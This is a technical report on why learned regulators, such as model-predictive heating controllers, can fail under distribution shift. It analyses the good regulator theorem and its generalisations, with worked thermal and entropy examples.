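# Regulation under distribution shift: why a controller whose model fits its training data can fail when conditions change

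## Regulation, models and distribution shift: the terms and the problem

Regulation means keeping some quantity within bounds despite outside disturbances. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature, and cruise control regulates a car's speed. Engineers now often build regulators by fitting a model, or a rule for acting, to recorded data. Such a regulator can match its data closely and still lose control of the real system when conditions differ from those in the data. Researchers call this difference *distribution shift*. Conditions that the data cover are *in distribution*, and all others are *out of distribution*.

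### A heating controller and its parts

A house with a heater illustrates the terms. The *system* is the part of the world whose outcomes somebody wants to keep within bounds, here the house. The *outcome* is the indoor temperature, which the occupants might want between 20 and 21 °C. *Disturbances* are influences that the regulator does not choose and must counter, here mainly the weather. The *regulator*, or *controller*, is whatever sets the heater power. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) points out that a thermometer alone is not a regulator, because it shows the temperature but does not return it to a set-point. The *policy* is the rule the regulator uses to turn what it observes or remembers into an action, such as "full power below 20 °C, off above 21 °C".

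A *dynamics model* predicts the system's next state from its present state and the action taken. For a house it can be very short. Raisch, Germann and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control*, use one that amounts to a single equation:

C · dT/dt = (T₀ − T)/R + A · S + Q

Here T is the indoor temperature, T₀ the outdoor temperature, S the sunshine and Q the heater power. R describes how well the walls resist heat loss, C how much heat the house stores per degree, and A how much sun comes in. Fitting the model to a particular house means finding R, C and A from measurements.

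The equation also shows why feedback matters. Suppose a house gains no heat from the sun and loses 200 watts for every degree of difference between inside and outside. Keeping it at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside then takes 4,000 watts. An *open-loop* controller, whose actions do not depend on the measured response, might run the heater at 4,000 watts. If the outdoor temperature drops to −10 °C, the house settles at 10 °C. A *closed-loop* controller measures the indoor temperature and adjusts the heater in response. If it supplies 4,000 watts plus another 2,000 for every degree the house falls below 20 °C, the house settles at about 19.1 °C on the same cold day, even though the controller's rule does not use the outdoor temperature.

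With feedback, each action changes the temperatures that the controller measures later, and those measurements change its later actions. A mistake can therefore affect later inputs and, in some systems, grow (*compounding error*).

Designers of a learned regulator can fit its policy directly, for instance by copying an expert's recorded actions (*behaviour cloning*), or they can fit a dynamics model and use it to choose actions, as in *model predictive control* (MPC). In a typical MPC heating system, a computer simulates possible heating plans for the next twelve hours, picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost and carries out only its first step. It then measures the room and starts again. The new measurement provides feedback, but the ranking of the plans depends entirely on the model.

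### What counts as good regulation

Designers of heating controllers usually add up a cost: a penalty whenever the room leaves the comfort band, plus a charge for heating. Cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication, offers a more abstract measure. *Shannon entropy* expresses how uncertain an outcome is, in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. Take two outcomes, "comfortable" and "too cold". If each occurs half the time, the entropy is 1 bit. If the room is comfortable 90% of the time, it is about 0.47 bits, and if the room is always comfortable, it is zero. (When all outcomes are equally likely, entropy equals the logarithm of their number, which the cybernetician Ross Ashby called *variety*.)

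Low entropy is a reasonable sign of regulation because a regulator that cancels every disturbance leaves the outcome constant, and Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 uses it as the criterion. But entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on which outcomes are wanted. A room that is too cold 90% of the time also has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and a house that is always too cold because its heater has permanently failed has an entropy of zero.

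*Regret* takes the preferences into account. It is the shortfall in expected performance against the best available policy. If the best policy would incur a penalty of 600 units over a month and the installed one incurs 960, the regret is 360. But a controller can have zero regret and still regulate badly. If the heater is too small for the winter, the house can freeze under a controller with zero regret, because no available policy would have done better.

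### Prediction error and outcome error

Prediction error and outcome error are easy to confuse, partly because both are measured in degrees. *Prediction error*, which designers minimise during training, is the distance between a model's forecasts and the temperatures in a data set. For a cloned policy, the counterpart is the distance between its actions and the expert's. *Outcome error* is the distance between the actual room temperature and the comfort band when the regulator acts, and it is the only one of these errors that the occupants feel.

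Raisch, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Very Exciting*, measured how much the two can differ. They trained neural networks of three designs on simulated data from 64 houses, then used each network for MPC in 32 other simulated houses for a month, without retraining. One set of networks was trained on data from ordinary operation, in which a simple thermostat tracked a set-point. Other sets were trained on data from the same houses under deliberate probing, for example with a heater that ramped between off and full power at random times. The team scored every network's forecasts in the new houses on both ordinary thermostat data and data from MPC operation. They also ran a conventional proportional-integral (PI) controller for comparison, which uses no predictive model and reacts to the present and accumulated gap from the set-point.

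| Controller | Training data | Prediction error, ordinary operation (K) | Prediction error, MPC operation (K) | Mean control cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | Ordinary | 0.069 | 3.564 | 81,198 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | Ordinary | 0.075 | 1.144 | 4,597 |
| Transformer | Ordinary | 0.033 | 1.313 | 15,703 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Ramp probing | 0.273 | 0.257 | 607 |
| Transformer | Ramp probing | 0.140 | 0.140 | 637 |
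| PI controller | None | – | – | 964 |

On ordinary data, the perceptron trained by probing had about four times the error of the one trained on ordinary operation, but its control cost was less than a hundredth as high. Every network trained on ordinary data did worse than the PI controller. The perceptron trained on ordinary operation used the least heating of all, about half as much as the one trained by probing, and nearly all of its control cost came from discomfort.

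Unfamiliar houses cannot explain the failure, since the networks trained on ordinary data predicted thermostat operation in those same houses to within 0.08 K. They failed because they had not been trained on the heating patterns that an optimiser produces. Their low error on thermostat data was therefore misleading, but prediction error can be a useful guide when it is measured on data from MPC operation. Raisch and colleagues found that the error on those data rose roughly in line with control cost.

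A normally run house yields poor data for this purpose because its occupants keep it comfortable. Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021), in *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, note that even several years of records will contain almost no heating in summer, so a network cannot learn from them what summer heating would do. They compared a standard recurrent network with one whose structure ensures that heating raises the predicted temperature. The standard network fitted the training data better, with an average loss of 0.76 against 1.91 (both scaled by a thousand), but it predicted warmer rooms with the cooling on than with the heating on. A controller using it could switch on the cooling to warm the house. On data held back from training, the standard network was somewhat worse, at 2.17 against 1.78, but that gap does not reveal that the predicted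 effect has the wrong sign.

A controller can also work with a model that is visibly wrong. *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024) describes a field trial in a detached house in Indiana that used a simple linear model fitted to a month of passive observation. In the middle of the cooling season, the model sometimes predicted a need for 700 to 1,000 watts of heating, but its temperature forecasts were accurate enough for control. A result in *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) may explain why crude models can be adequate. In a building with several zones, a linear model understated the effects of heating and cooling but kept them in the right order, while two neural models got the order wrong.

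The problem also occurs in systems other than houses. In *model-based reinforcement learning*, a program learns a dynamics model and uses it to find actions that earn reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the problem "objective mismatch". Training improves the likelihood of one-step predictions in the hope that control will improve too, but the two do not always improve together. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026) reports the same problem in laser heating, where average accuracy in open-loop tests did not reliably predict behaviour in the closed loop.

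### Five kinds of shift

Conditions can change in several ways, and a regulator that handles one change may fail under another. The feedback controller from the worked example, with its gain of 2,000 watts per degree, helps illustrate the differences.

- New disturbances. The records stop at 0 °C outdoors and a −10 °C night arrives. The house obeys the same equation as before, but a learned model has no examples from this part of it.
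- Changed dynamics. A window jams open and the house now loses 400 watts per degree. At 0 °C outdoors the feedback controller holds about 18.3 °C, while a fixed 4,000 watts would leave the room at 10 °C.
- Changed observations. Somebody moves the sensor into the sun, where it reads three degrees too high. The reading settles near 20 °C and the room near 17 °C. In this case feedback does the damage, since an open-loop heater would have ignored the sensor.
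- A changed target. A new tenant wants 23 °C. The dynamics model is as good as it was, and an MPC controller needs only a new number in its cost. A policy cloned from the old thermostat goes on aiming for 20 °C.
- States reached only because of the regulator's own actions. An MPC controller turns the heating off for hours and then runs it at full power before the evening, which the old thermostat never did. House, weather, sensor and target may all be exactly as they were.

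Not everyone would count the last of these as a shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the interaction: the starting state, the observations, the dynamics, the reward, or the way hardware and software carry out the policy (lower numerical precision, for example). It treats new states that a learned policy visits as a consequence of learning. That definition suits anyone who wants to know what in the world changed. This report uses a broader one because it asks whether a good fit still protects the outcome, and a regulator that steers itself outside its data loses that protection even if the world has not changed.

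Real failures often involve several kinds of shift. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) trained a small network on a toy model of an exoskeleton joint, a simulated oscillator following a gentle wave. The network's error on the training task was 0.0001. When it was added to a conventional feedback controller with its weights frozen, 64 of 100 simulated runs diverged. Lippi attributes this to the network's effect on the states it encounters. But the deployed system also had to follow a much larger wave, at which a stiffness too small to notice during training began to matter. Because the target changed along with the states, the number of diverged runs doesn't show how much each change contributed.

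### The question, and what could answer it

Suppose a regulator has a small prediction error on its training data, and conditions then shift in one or more of the five ways. The problem is to determine under which assumptions the small training error guarantees a small outcome error or a small regret, and under which it guarantees neither.

Suppose that the dynamics and sensors stay the same, and that no combination of state and action is more than κ times as common in operation as in the training data. Then the average prediction error in operation is at most κ times the average in training. If κ is 2, the average error can at most double. If operation includes combinations missing from the training data, κ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The same reasoning applies to any two data sets. In the heating study, the ordinary-data perceptron's error was about fifty times larger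 on MPC data than on thermostat data from the same houses, so κ between those two sets must have been at least about fifty.

Even a small κ limits only the errors in the forecasts. Drawing a conclusion about the room temperature requires a further assumption about how strongly one wrong action affects later states. If the dynamics themselves change, the inequality no longer applies, because the training data record how the house responded before the change.

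Proofs, experiments and case reports have different strengths and limits. A proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, but an engineer cannot use it to check whether a given house meets them, and nobody can determine κ from the training data alone. Experiments can isolate a cause. Raisch and colleagues ran the same 32 houses through the same January with networks trained on different data, so within each network design, the difference in cost must come from the data. However, the houses were single-zone simulations, and the controllers received perfect weather forecasts. Case reports cover real equipment with worn parts in real weather, but they usually lack a second run in which nothing changed. According to Wibowo and colleagues, when nobody controlled the change, a drop in performance may reveal that something shifted, but working out which component shifted remains an unsolved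 problem.

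## What the good regulator theorem proves

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved the good regulator theorem in 1970. Writers on regulation often cite it for the claim that any successful regulator must contain a model of the system it controls, but the theorem is much narrower. If the claim were true in a strong sense, success in training would show that a regulator had learned something about the system, which it might still use after conditions changed. The theorem is easiest to understand by starting with an older result of Ashby's, the *law of requisite variety*.

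### The law of requisite variety

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treated regulation as a table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. The disturbance selects the row, the regulator selects the column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. For example, the house from the previous section loses 200 watts per degree, so every 1,000 watts of heating keeps it another 5 °C above the outdoor temperature.

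| Outdoor temperature | 2,000 W | 3,000 W | 4,000 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 20 °C | 25 °C | 30 °C |
| 5 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C | 25 °C |
| 0 °C | 10 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C |

Ashby assumed that, for any fixed response, different disturbances give different outcomes. The house meets this assumption. If the heater sticks at 3,000 watts, for example, three outdoor temperatures produce three different indoor temperatures. A regulator that can use all three settings can keep the room at 20 °C in all three cases. Ashby summarized the general result as "only variety can destroy variety". The number of distinct outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, because some response must be used for at least that many disturbances, each of which leads to a different outcome.

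The same bound holds for entropy. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and Z the outcome. (R and, further on, S no longer stand for the walls' resistance and the sunshine.) A vertical bar means "once we know", so H(Z|R) is the average uncertainty about the outcome once we know the response. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Knowing the response cannot increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R).
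2. By Ashby's assumption, once the response is fixed, the outcome reveals the disturbance and the disturbance determines the outcome. Hence H(Z|R) = H(D|R).
3. By the rules of conditional entropy, H(D|R) = H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).
4. H(R|D) cannot be negative, which leaves

H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

The term dropped in the last step, H(R|D), measures how randomly the regulator responds to a known disturbance. It can only raise the minimum, so random responses do not help. Suppose four outdoor temperatures are equally likely, so H(D) is 2 bits, and the heater has two settings, so H(R) is at most 1 bit. At least 1 bit of uncertainty about the room temperature then remains, whatever rule the controller follows. Heylighen and Joslyn (1993), in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, note a formal parallel with Claude Shannon's tenth theorem, which concerns the capacity a correction channel needs to remove the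 errors from a noisy message.

If the assumption fails and up to k disturbances can share an outcome under the same response, the minimum falls by log₂ k bits. For example, occupants who distinguish only "comfortable" from "too cold" will give the same label to several outdoor temperatures at one heater setting.

When the distribution shifts, the law can show that a regulator has too few responses, but not that it will use the right ones. If the weather becomes more varied, H(D) rises, and a heater with too few settings can no longer compensate. If four colder temperatures instead replace the four familiar ones, each as likely as the one it replaced, H(D) is still 2 bits and the bound is unchanged, but every response the regulator learned may now be wrong.

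### Conant and Ashby's setup and proof

The 1970 theorem concerns which response a regulator picks in each state. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) use an airport as an example. The disturbances include snow and mechanical emergencies, the system states include the aircraft's positions and fuel levels, and the regulator's responses are events in the control tower. Conant and Ashby begin with a set of good outcomes that the regulator should ensure, but then define successful regulation as making the outcome entropy, H(Z), as small as possible. They do this partly because entropy also applies to outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

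The proof assumes a fixed function ψ that gives the outcome Z = ψ(R, S) for each response R and system state S, and a fixed probability distribution p(S) that describes how often each state occurs. It defines the regulator as a conditional distribution p(R|S), which gives the probability of each response in each state. Conant and Ashby therefore assume that the regulator has full access to the system's state.

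Their central lemma is that, in any state that occurs, an optimal regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes. For example, suppose that the three outdoor temperatures in the table are equally likely and that the regulator sets the heater correctly at 10 °C and at 0 °C, but at 5 °C it tosses a coin to choose between 3,000 and 2,000 watts. The room is then at 20 °C five-sixths of the time and at 15 °C one-sixth of the time, an entropy of about 0.65 bits. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always reduces entropy, so the regulator can lower it by choosing 3,000 watts more often. If it always chooses 3,000 watts, the entropy is zero. The same argument works for any regulator that mixes outcomes within a state, so no such regulator can be optimal.

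An optimal regulator may still mix responses that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity, so for each state they keep only one of the equally good responses, which leaves H(Z) unchanged. This gives a rule h: S → R that assigns a single response to each state. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows such a rule, and they call the regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

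Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that because the theorem is restricted to the simplest regulators, it covers only some good regulators, although the original paper's title refers to all of them. They credit earlier blog posts by John Baez (2016) and John Wentworth (2021) with noticing the gap.

### Why the "model" is a weak one

The rule h assigns a heating power to each outdoor temperature. For the house, it consists of three entries: 2,000 watts at 10 °C, 3,000 at 5 °C and 4,000 at 0 °C. It predicts nothing, so it differs from the dynamics model that readers will probably think of when they hear that a controller contains a model. The three entries don't determine how warm the room would be with 2,000 watts at 0 °C, because two houses could share them and differ in every other cell of the table. An MPC controller needs those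 other cells to rank its heating plans.

The rule h may also assign the same response to two states, if that response is best in both. The state then can't be inferred from the response. In an extreme case, h is constant. Suppose that outcomes are classed only as "cold", "comfortable" or "hot", and that the house is cold in any winter weather with the heater off. A regulator that never turns the heater on then achieves an outcome entropy of zero. It is deterministic and about as simple as a regulator can be, so it satisfies the theorem and qualifies as a model of the house.

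Ashby's earlier assumption, that different states always give different outcomes under the same response, rules this case out. Under that assumption, a regulator that holds the outcome perfectly constant must respond differently to every state that occurs, so an observer could infer the state from the response. This one-to-one code for the states is the strongest kind of "model" that the two results together establish, and it contains no information about how the system moves from one state to the next.

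Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator that knows the system's state gains nothing by acting randomly when the goal is the lowest possible entropy of outcomes. This result is too weak to support their conclusions that model-making had become compulsory and that the brain must model its environment. They drew these conclusions even though they knew that "model" is hard to define. Their examples range from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to subway maps that preserve only the connections, and they conceded that no natural boundary separates models from other things.

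### Optimal under one distribution

The proof holds p(S) fixed, and this limits what it can imply about shift. The probability of an outcome z is

p(z) = Σₛ p(s) · P(the regulator's response in state s leads to z)

If a state never occurs in training, its p(s) is zero, so the regulator's response to it has no effect on H(Z). For example, two controllers could both follow the three correct entries for the house but differ at −10 °C, which never occurred in training. One would supply 6,000 watts and the other would turn the heater off. Both are deterministic and optimal in training. If a quarter of days are later at −10 °C, the first controller keeps the room at 20 °C on those days, while the second lets it fall to −10 °C. The theorem gives no reason to expect one controller rather than the other.

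A learned regulator can also fail in rare states, because it is only approximately optimal. Suppose a state occurs once in a thousand times and the regulator always sends it to the same wrong outcome. This adds only about 0.011 bits to an outcome entropy that would otherwise be zero. A designer who accepts any regulator within 0.02 bits of the optimum would accept this one, and would discover the mistake only if the state became common.

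A change in how often familiar states occur can change the best rule, even if no new state appears. Suppose that the house can only reach 20 °C on half of all days and only 18 °C on 30% of days, and that the regulator can choose between the two on the remaining 20%. If it picks 20 °C when it has a choice, the temperatures split 70 to 30 and the entropy is 0.88 bits. If it picks 18 °C, the split is even and the entropy is 1 bit, so 20 °C is the better choice. If the frequencies of the two restricted kinds of day are swapped, 18 °C becomes the better choice, although the house behaves as it did before. This reversal comes from judging the regulator by entropy. A tenant who prefers 20 °C wants it whenever it is possible, however common the other days are.

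Conant and Ashby write that if the statistics of the system change slowly, the theorem holds over any period in which p(S) is roughly constant, and the map "will change appropriately". But this is a change in which map would be optimal. A regulator with fixed weights keeps the old map, and the proof does not describe how a regulator would get from one map to the next.

The other kinds of shift fall outside the setup. Changed dynamics would alter ψ, which the proof holds fixed. A faulty sensor would break the assumption that the regulator knows the state. A change of target cannot be represented, because entropy does not involve a target. Because Conant and Ashby compare all regulators under the same p(S), the regulator's own actions cannot affect which states occur. They say the theorem also applies to regulators that respond to errors, although they consider these inferior to regulators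 that respond to causes. Their example of the better kind is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air, whose brain temperature rises without first falling because its skin has already sensed the cold. But the proof covers only one choice, with the frequencies of the states given in advance, so it cannot show how a small mistake affects later states.

### When the regulator cannot see the whole state

Most regulators see only part of the system. In 2021, Wentworth proposed a version of the theorem in which the regulator must infer the state S from an observation X. He also replaced the goal of low entropy with high expected utility, a score for how desirable the outcomes are. After a reading x, the best response is the one with the highest expected utility given P(S|X = x), the *posterior distribution* over states. If two readings give the same posterior, the same responses are best for both, and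 a regulator without needless variation responds to both in the same way. It therefore behaves as if it worked out the posterior from the reading and chose its response using only the posterior.

Wentworth was unsure whether this would also hold for entropy. With utility, the regulator can choose its response to each reading separately, but with entropy, as in the example of the 18 °C and 20 °C days, the best response to one reading depends on what happens after the others. Alfred Harwood settled the question in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. His version of the theorem allows for partial observation, such as a regulator that sees five bits of a ten-bit state, and for outcomes that remain partly random even when the state and the response are known.

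Harwood considers a regulator that, on some reading, picks response a with probability q and response b otherwise. Let Pₐ be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always picked a on that reading, and P_b the distribution if it always picked b. The actual distribution is a mixture of the two, and the entropy of a mixture is never below the weighted average of the entropies of its parts:

H(q·Pₐ + (1 − q)·P_b) ≥ q·H(Pₐ) + (1 − q)·H(P_b)

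At least one pure choice is therefore as good as the mixture, and strictly better if Pₐ and P_b differ. A regulator that minimises entropy without needless randomness must always respond to a given reading in the same way. By a similar argument, it must also respond in the same way to any two readings with the same posterior.

Harwood states that his result and the two before it are behavioural. They relate a regulator's inputs to its outputs and imply nothing about its internal structure, so a lookup table can satisfy them as well as a simulator can. In the discussion below his post, he calls the setup a toy model and adds that the theorems concern optimal behaviour, not how a regulator learns it. This distinction matters for a learned regulator because one with a small training error is not necessarily optimal.

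Replacing the state with a posterior also creates a new way to fail, because the posterior depends on how readings and states were related when the regulator was optimal. With the previous section's sensor in the sun, a reading of 20 °C now means the room is at 17 °C. The posterior for that reading has changed, but the regulator still responds as the old posterior required. If a reading had zero probability before the shift, its posterior is undefined, and the requirement to treat equal posteriors equally does not limit the regulator's response to it.

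### Storing information before the task is known

Wentworth then proved a stronger result, which people have called the "Gooder Regulator" theorem. In this version, the regulator receives an observation X and stores a summary of it, M, before it receives a second input, Y, that specifies its task. It must then choose its response using only M and Y. For example, a heating controller might measure the weather at noon, store a short summary, and receive the tenant's preferred temperature in the evening.

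Wentworth assumes that the regulator is optimal, that M contains no more information than the regulator needs, and that the possible tasks are varied enough. Varied enough means that for any two different posteriors over the state, at least one possible task has different best responses under the two. Observations that lead to different posteriors must therefore produce different values of M, because some task requires the regulator to tell them apart. No task requires it to distinguish observations that lead to the same posterior, so a minimal M omits that distinction. M therefore corresponds one-to-one to the posterior, although the regulator may encode the posterior in any form.

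This comes much closer to what people usually mean by a model, since it constrains what the regulator stores as well as what it does. It also helps with one kind of shift. If the tenant often asked for 18 °C in training and now usually asks for 23 °C, a regulator that was optimal for every possible request, including both of these, still has the information it needs. If the tenant had only ever wanted 20 °C, the summary would need to record only how hard to run the heater, and a new request could depend on something the regulator discarded at noon. The theorem also does not help if the relation between the noon weather and the evening state changes, because the regulator will have stored a posterior based on the old relation. Other theorems assume good performance under many changes to the system itself and support stronger conclusions about causal knowledge.

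### Feedback and the beliefs an observer can ascribe

Virgo and colleagues describe a controller that acts repeatedly on a system that responds, which none of these versions does. In their setting, time advances in steps, and both the regulator and its environment are deterministic. At each step the regulator acts according to its internal state, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the regulator updates its internal state. An observer specifies which joint states of regulator and environment count as good. The regulator is a good one if there is a non-empty set of good joint states that the coupled system never leaves once inside.

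The observer can then use this set to ascribe beliefs to the regulator. For example, a thermostat and a room might never leave a set in which the room is between 19 and 21 °C whenever the thermostat is in its "on" state, and between 20 and 22 °C whenever it is in its "off" state. The observer can describe a thermostat in the "on" state as believing that the room is between 19 and 21 °C. In general, the ascribed belief consists of all the environment states that the set pairs with the regulator's current internal state. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently. The regulator's action would lead from each environment state it considers possible to a next state, and its next belief must include all of these next states that are compatible with the new sensor reading. The next belief may also include other states, which would make it vaguer.

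Every good regulator has a model in this sense, including the noisy or needlessly complicated ones that Conant and Ashby set aside, provided that any randomness can be represented as part of a deterministic system. However, the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer always ascribes the same belief to it. The model also need not match the regulator's actual surroundings, because an observer may interpret a regulator as having a model of any environment in which it would succeed. For example, if a thermostat could regulate either of two very different houses, an observer could interpret it as having a model of either one.

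This version has an advantage under shift because it involves no probabilities. As long as the coupled system starts inside the set and follows the same dynamics, every path is safe, however rare, so a change in how often each path occurs does no harm. However, that safety is part of the definition of a good regulator. The theorem restates it in terms of beliefs and does not show that a regulator with a good training record has it. If a jammed window changes how the house responds, someone has to show again that a suitable set exists. Virgo and colleagues also discuss sensor readings that are impossible according to the regulator's ascribed beliefs. Such a reading shows that the regulator's model is wrong, but it leaves no environment state that fits those beliefs, so the consistency rule is satisfied automatically and permits any belief.

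### Inferring a model from a single run

In the remaining version, one infers the model from a record of successful regulation. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, replaces entropy with *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a string x. Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single recorded string and needs no probability distribution over disturbances. Ruffini compares a record of the system's output with the regulator on to one of the same length with it off. The regulator counts as good if the output record is simpler with it on, that is, if the gap Δ = K(off) − K(on) is positive.

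He treats the world W and the regulator W interacts with, R, as two programs, and measures how much information they share:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

This is the number of bits saved by describing the two together instead of separately. (M here is a quantity of information, not Wentworth's stored summary.) Ruffini also assumes that shorter programs are more probable in advance, with each extra bit halving the probability. For any pair of programs that could have produced the observed record x, he then shows that

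P(W, R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

where C is a constant that depends on the choice of computer. If the gap is 50 bits and a proposed pair shares only 20, the bound on that pair's probability is C · 2⁻³⁰. Ruffini goes on to infer that low shared information is exponentially unlikely overall. That step needs more than the inequality, which limits each pair separately, because the number of possible pairs grows rapidly with their length.

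Sharing information is a modest requirement. Ruffini argues that an ordinary on/off thermostat meets it because its rule reflects that heating raises the temperature. The thermostat would fail the internal model principle, a result in control theory that requires an exact regulator to reproduce the source of the signals it must follow or cancel. Simplicity has the same weakness as low entropy, since a room that stays at −10 °C produces a very simple record. Nobody can compute K exactly. Ruffini suggests estimating it with an ordinary file compressor, but a compressor gives only an upper limit on each complexity, so the difference between two compressed lengths may be larger or smaller than the true difference.

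A large gap is evidence about the run that produced it. Two regulators that send the same signals throughout a winter leave the same record and have the same Δ, even if they would respond in opposite ways to the first hot day. Ruffini's prior gives more weight to the shorter program, which may not be the one that handles the heat correctly. The shared information may also concern a feature of the house that later changes, such as how quickly it loses heat with the windows shut.

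## When a compressed model drops a distinction the regulator needs

A regulator rarely stores everything about its system. A model or memory that treats some different states as one is a *compression*. It can work perfectly in training and still lack a distinction that the regulator needs later.

### A two-bit example

Suppose the system's state consists of two bits, x and y, and the regulator chooses a response r from 0, 1, 2 and 3. The outcome is

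z = (2x + y − r) mod 4

where "mod 4" means the remainder after division by four, so that −1 becomes 3. The target is z = 0. In training, y always equals x. Only two states occur, and they need the responses 0 and 3. A regulator that stores only x and plays r = 3x therefore hits the target every time.

Then x and y become independent, and all four states become equally likely. The table gives the outcomes under three rules.

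| State (x, y) | Response needed | Outcome with r = 3x | Outcome with r = 2x | Outcome with r = 2x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome entropy | | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The old rule now leaves 1.5 bits of entropy. The rule r = 2x leaves 1 bit, and no rule based on x alone can do better, because for any given x and r, the two equally likely values of y lead to different outcomes. A regulator that stores both bits can reduce the entropy to zero.

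The loss of 1.5 bits therefore has two parts. Half a bit comes from an outdated rule, and a designer can recover it by refitting the rule to new data. The remaining 1 bit comes from missing memory, and refitting cannot recover it while the regulator stores only x.

Refitting helps less in this case than the entropy suggests. The old rule, r = 3x, and the refitted rule, r = 2x, both hit the target half of the time, and refitting only makes the misses identical. After other shifts, refitting can restore perfect regulation. If y becomes the opposite of x, the old rule never hits the target, but r = 1 + x always does. One stored bit is enough again because x determines y.

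A designer cannot tell from the training data which kind of loss will occur. As long as y equals x, the rules r = 3x and r = 2x + y perform identically, so a designer who prefers the simpler of two equally accurate regulators will choose r = 3x, which stores only x.

### When merging states does no harm

Storing only x merges the states (0, 0) and (0, 1), which need different responses. Merging states is harmless if they can share a response. To make this precise, let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An action is near-optimal in s if its Q is within some tolerance ε of the best. A compression is harmless for a set of conditions only if, under each condition, every group of merged states has at least one action that is near-optimal in all the group's states that occur.

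The shared action may differ between conditions. In the two-bit example, the states with x = 0 need the response 0 in training and 1 after y becomes the opposite of x. Someone must then refit the regulator, or the regulator must detect which condition holds. A frozen regulator without that information needs one action that works under every condition.

When a regulator acts repeatedly, it may need to distinguish two states that call for the same action now, because the difference may matter later. The heating controller that measures the weather at noon and learns the tenant's wishes in the evening is an example. Feedback can also excite a machine's fastest motions when the model omits them, a problem that control theory treats separately.

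Like a mistake in a rare state, a bad merger is easy to overlook in training if the merged cases seldom need different responses. Suppose y = 1 in a fraction p of the cases with x = 0, and a correct response scores 1. The best single response to x = 0 then loses, on average, only the smaller of p and 1 − p in those cases.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call such mergers *state abstraction*. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, combined earlier proposals into one theory. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the present state and action fix the probabilities of the next state.) *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* distinguishes five types of abstraction and discusses how to transfer them between decision problems.

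*Bisimulation*, a strict rule, merges two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group of merged states with the same probability. A looser rule merges two states if their optimal values Q agree for every action, even if the states lead to different places. Under either rule, merged states share their best actions, so the harmlessness condition holds exactly, and it still holds if only the frequencies of the states change.

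Neither rule gives any guarantee once the dynamics or the rewards change. In a well-sealed house, calm and windy hours at the same outdoor temperature may behave identically, so bisimulation merges them. If a window jams open, wind affects the indoor temperature, and the merged hours need different amounts of heating.

A change in rewards can also make the looser rule fail. Suppose that in two states of the house, A and B, heating at once costs a total of 2 and waiting costs 3. The rule merges the two states. Waiting costs 2.5 in discomfort and 0.5 in electricity in both states. Heating at once costs 1.5 in discomfort and 0.5 in electricity in A, but in B the whole cost of 2 is electricity. If the price of electricity doubles, waiting costs 3.5 in both states, while heating at once costs 2.5 in A and 4 in B. The controller should now heat at once in A and wait in B, but it can't because its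 model treats A and B as the same state.

Exact mergers are also rare in practice, because situations are seldom exactly alike. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) notes this problem and studies the merging of similar states instead. If the Q-values of two states differ by at most ε for every action, then the best action in one state, taken in the other, has a value within 2ε of the best available there. For a regulator that acts repeatedly, the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the *discount factor*, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ = 0.99, the total loss can be as much as 200ε.

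### Models that preserve only values

The same question arises for a dynamics model that a regulator uses for planning. Must the model predict everything about the next state, or only what affects the choice of action? Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model of limited capacity should concentrate on what planning will use. Their definition rests on one step of planning, the *Bellman update*:

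T v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ · v(S′)]

Here v assigns a value to each state, A is the action a given policy takes in s, and S′ is the next state. The update averages the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same updates for every combination of policy and function in those sets.

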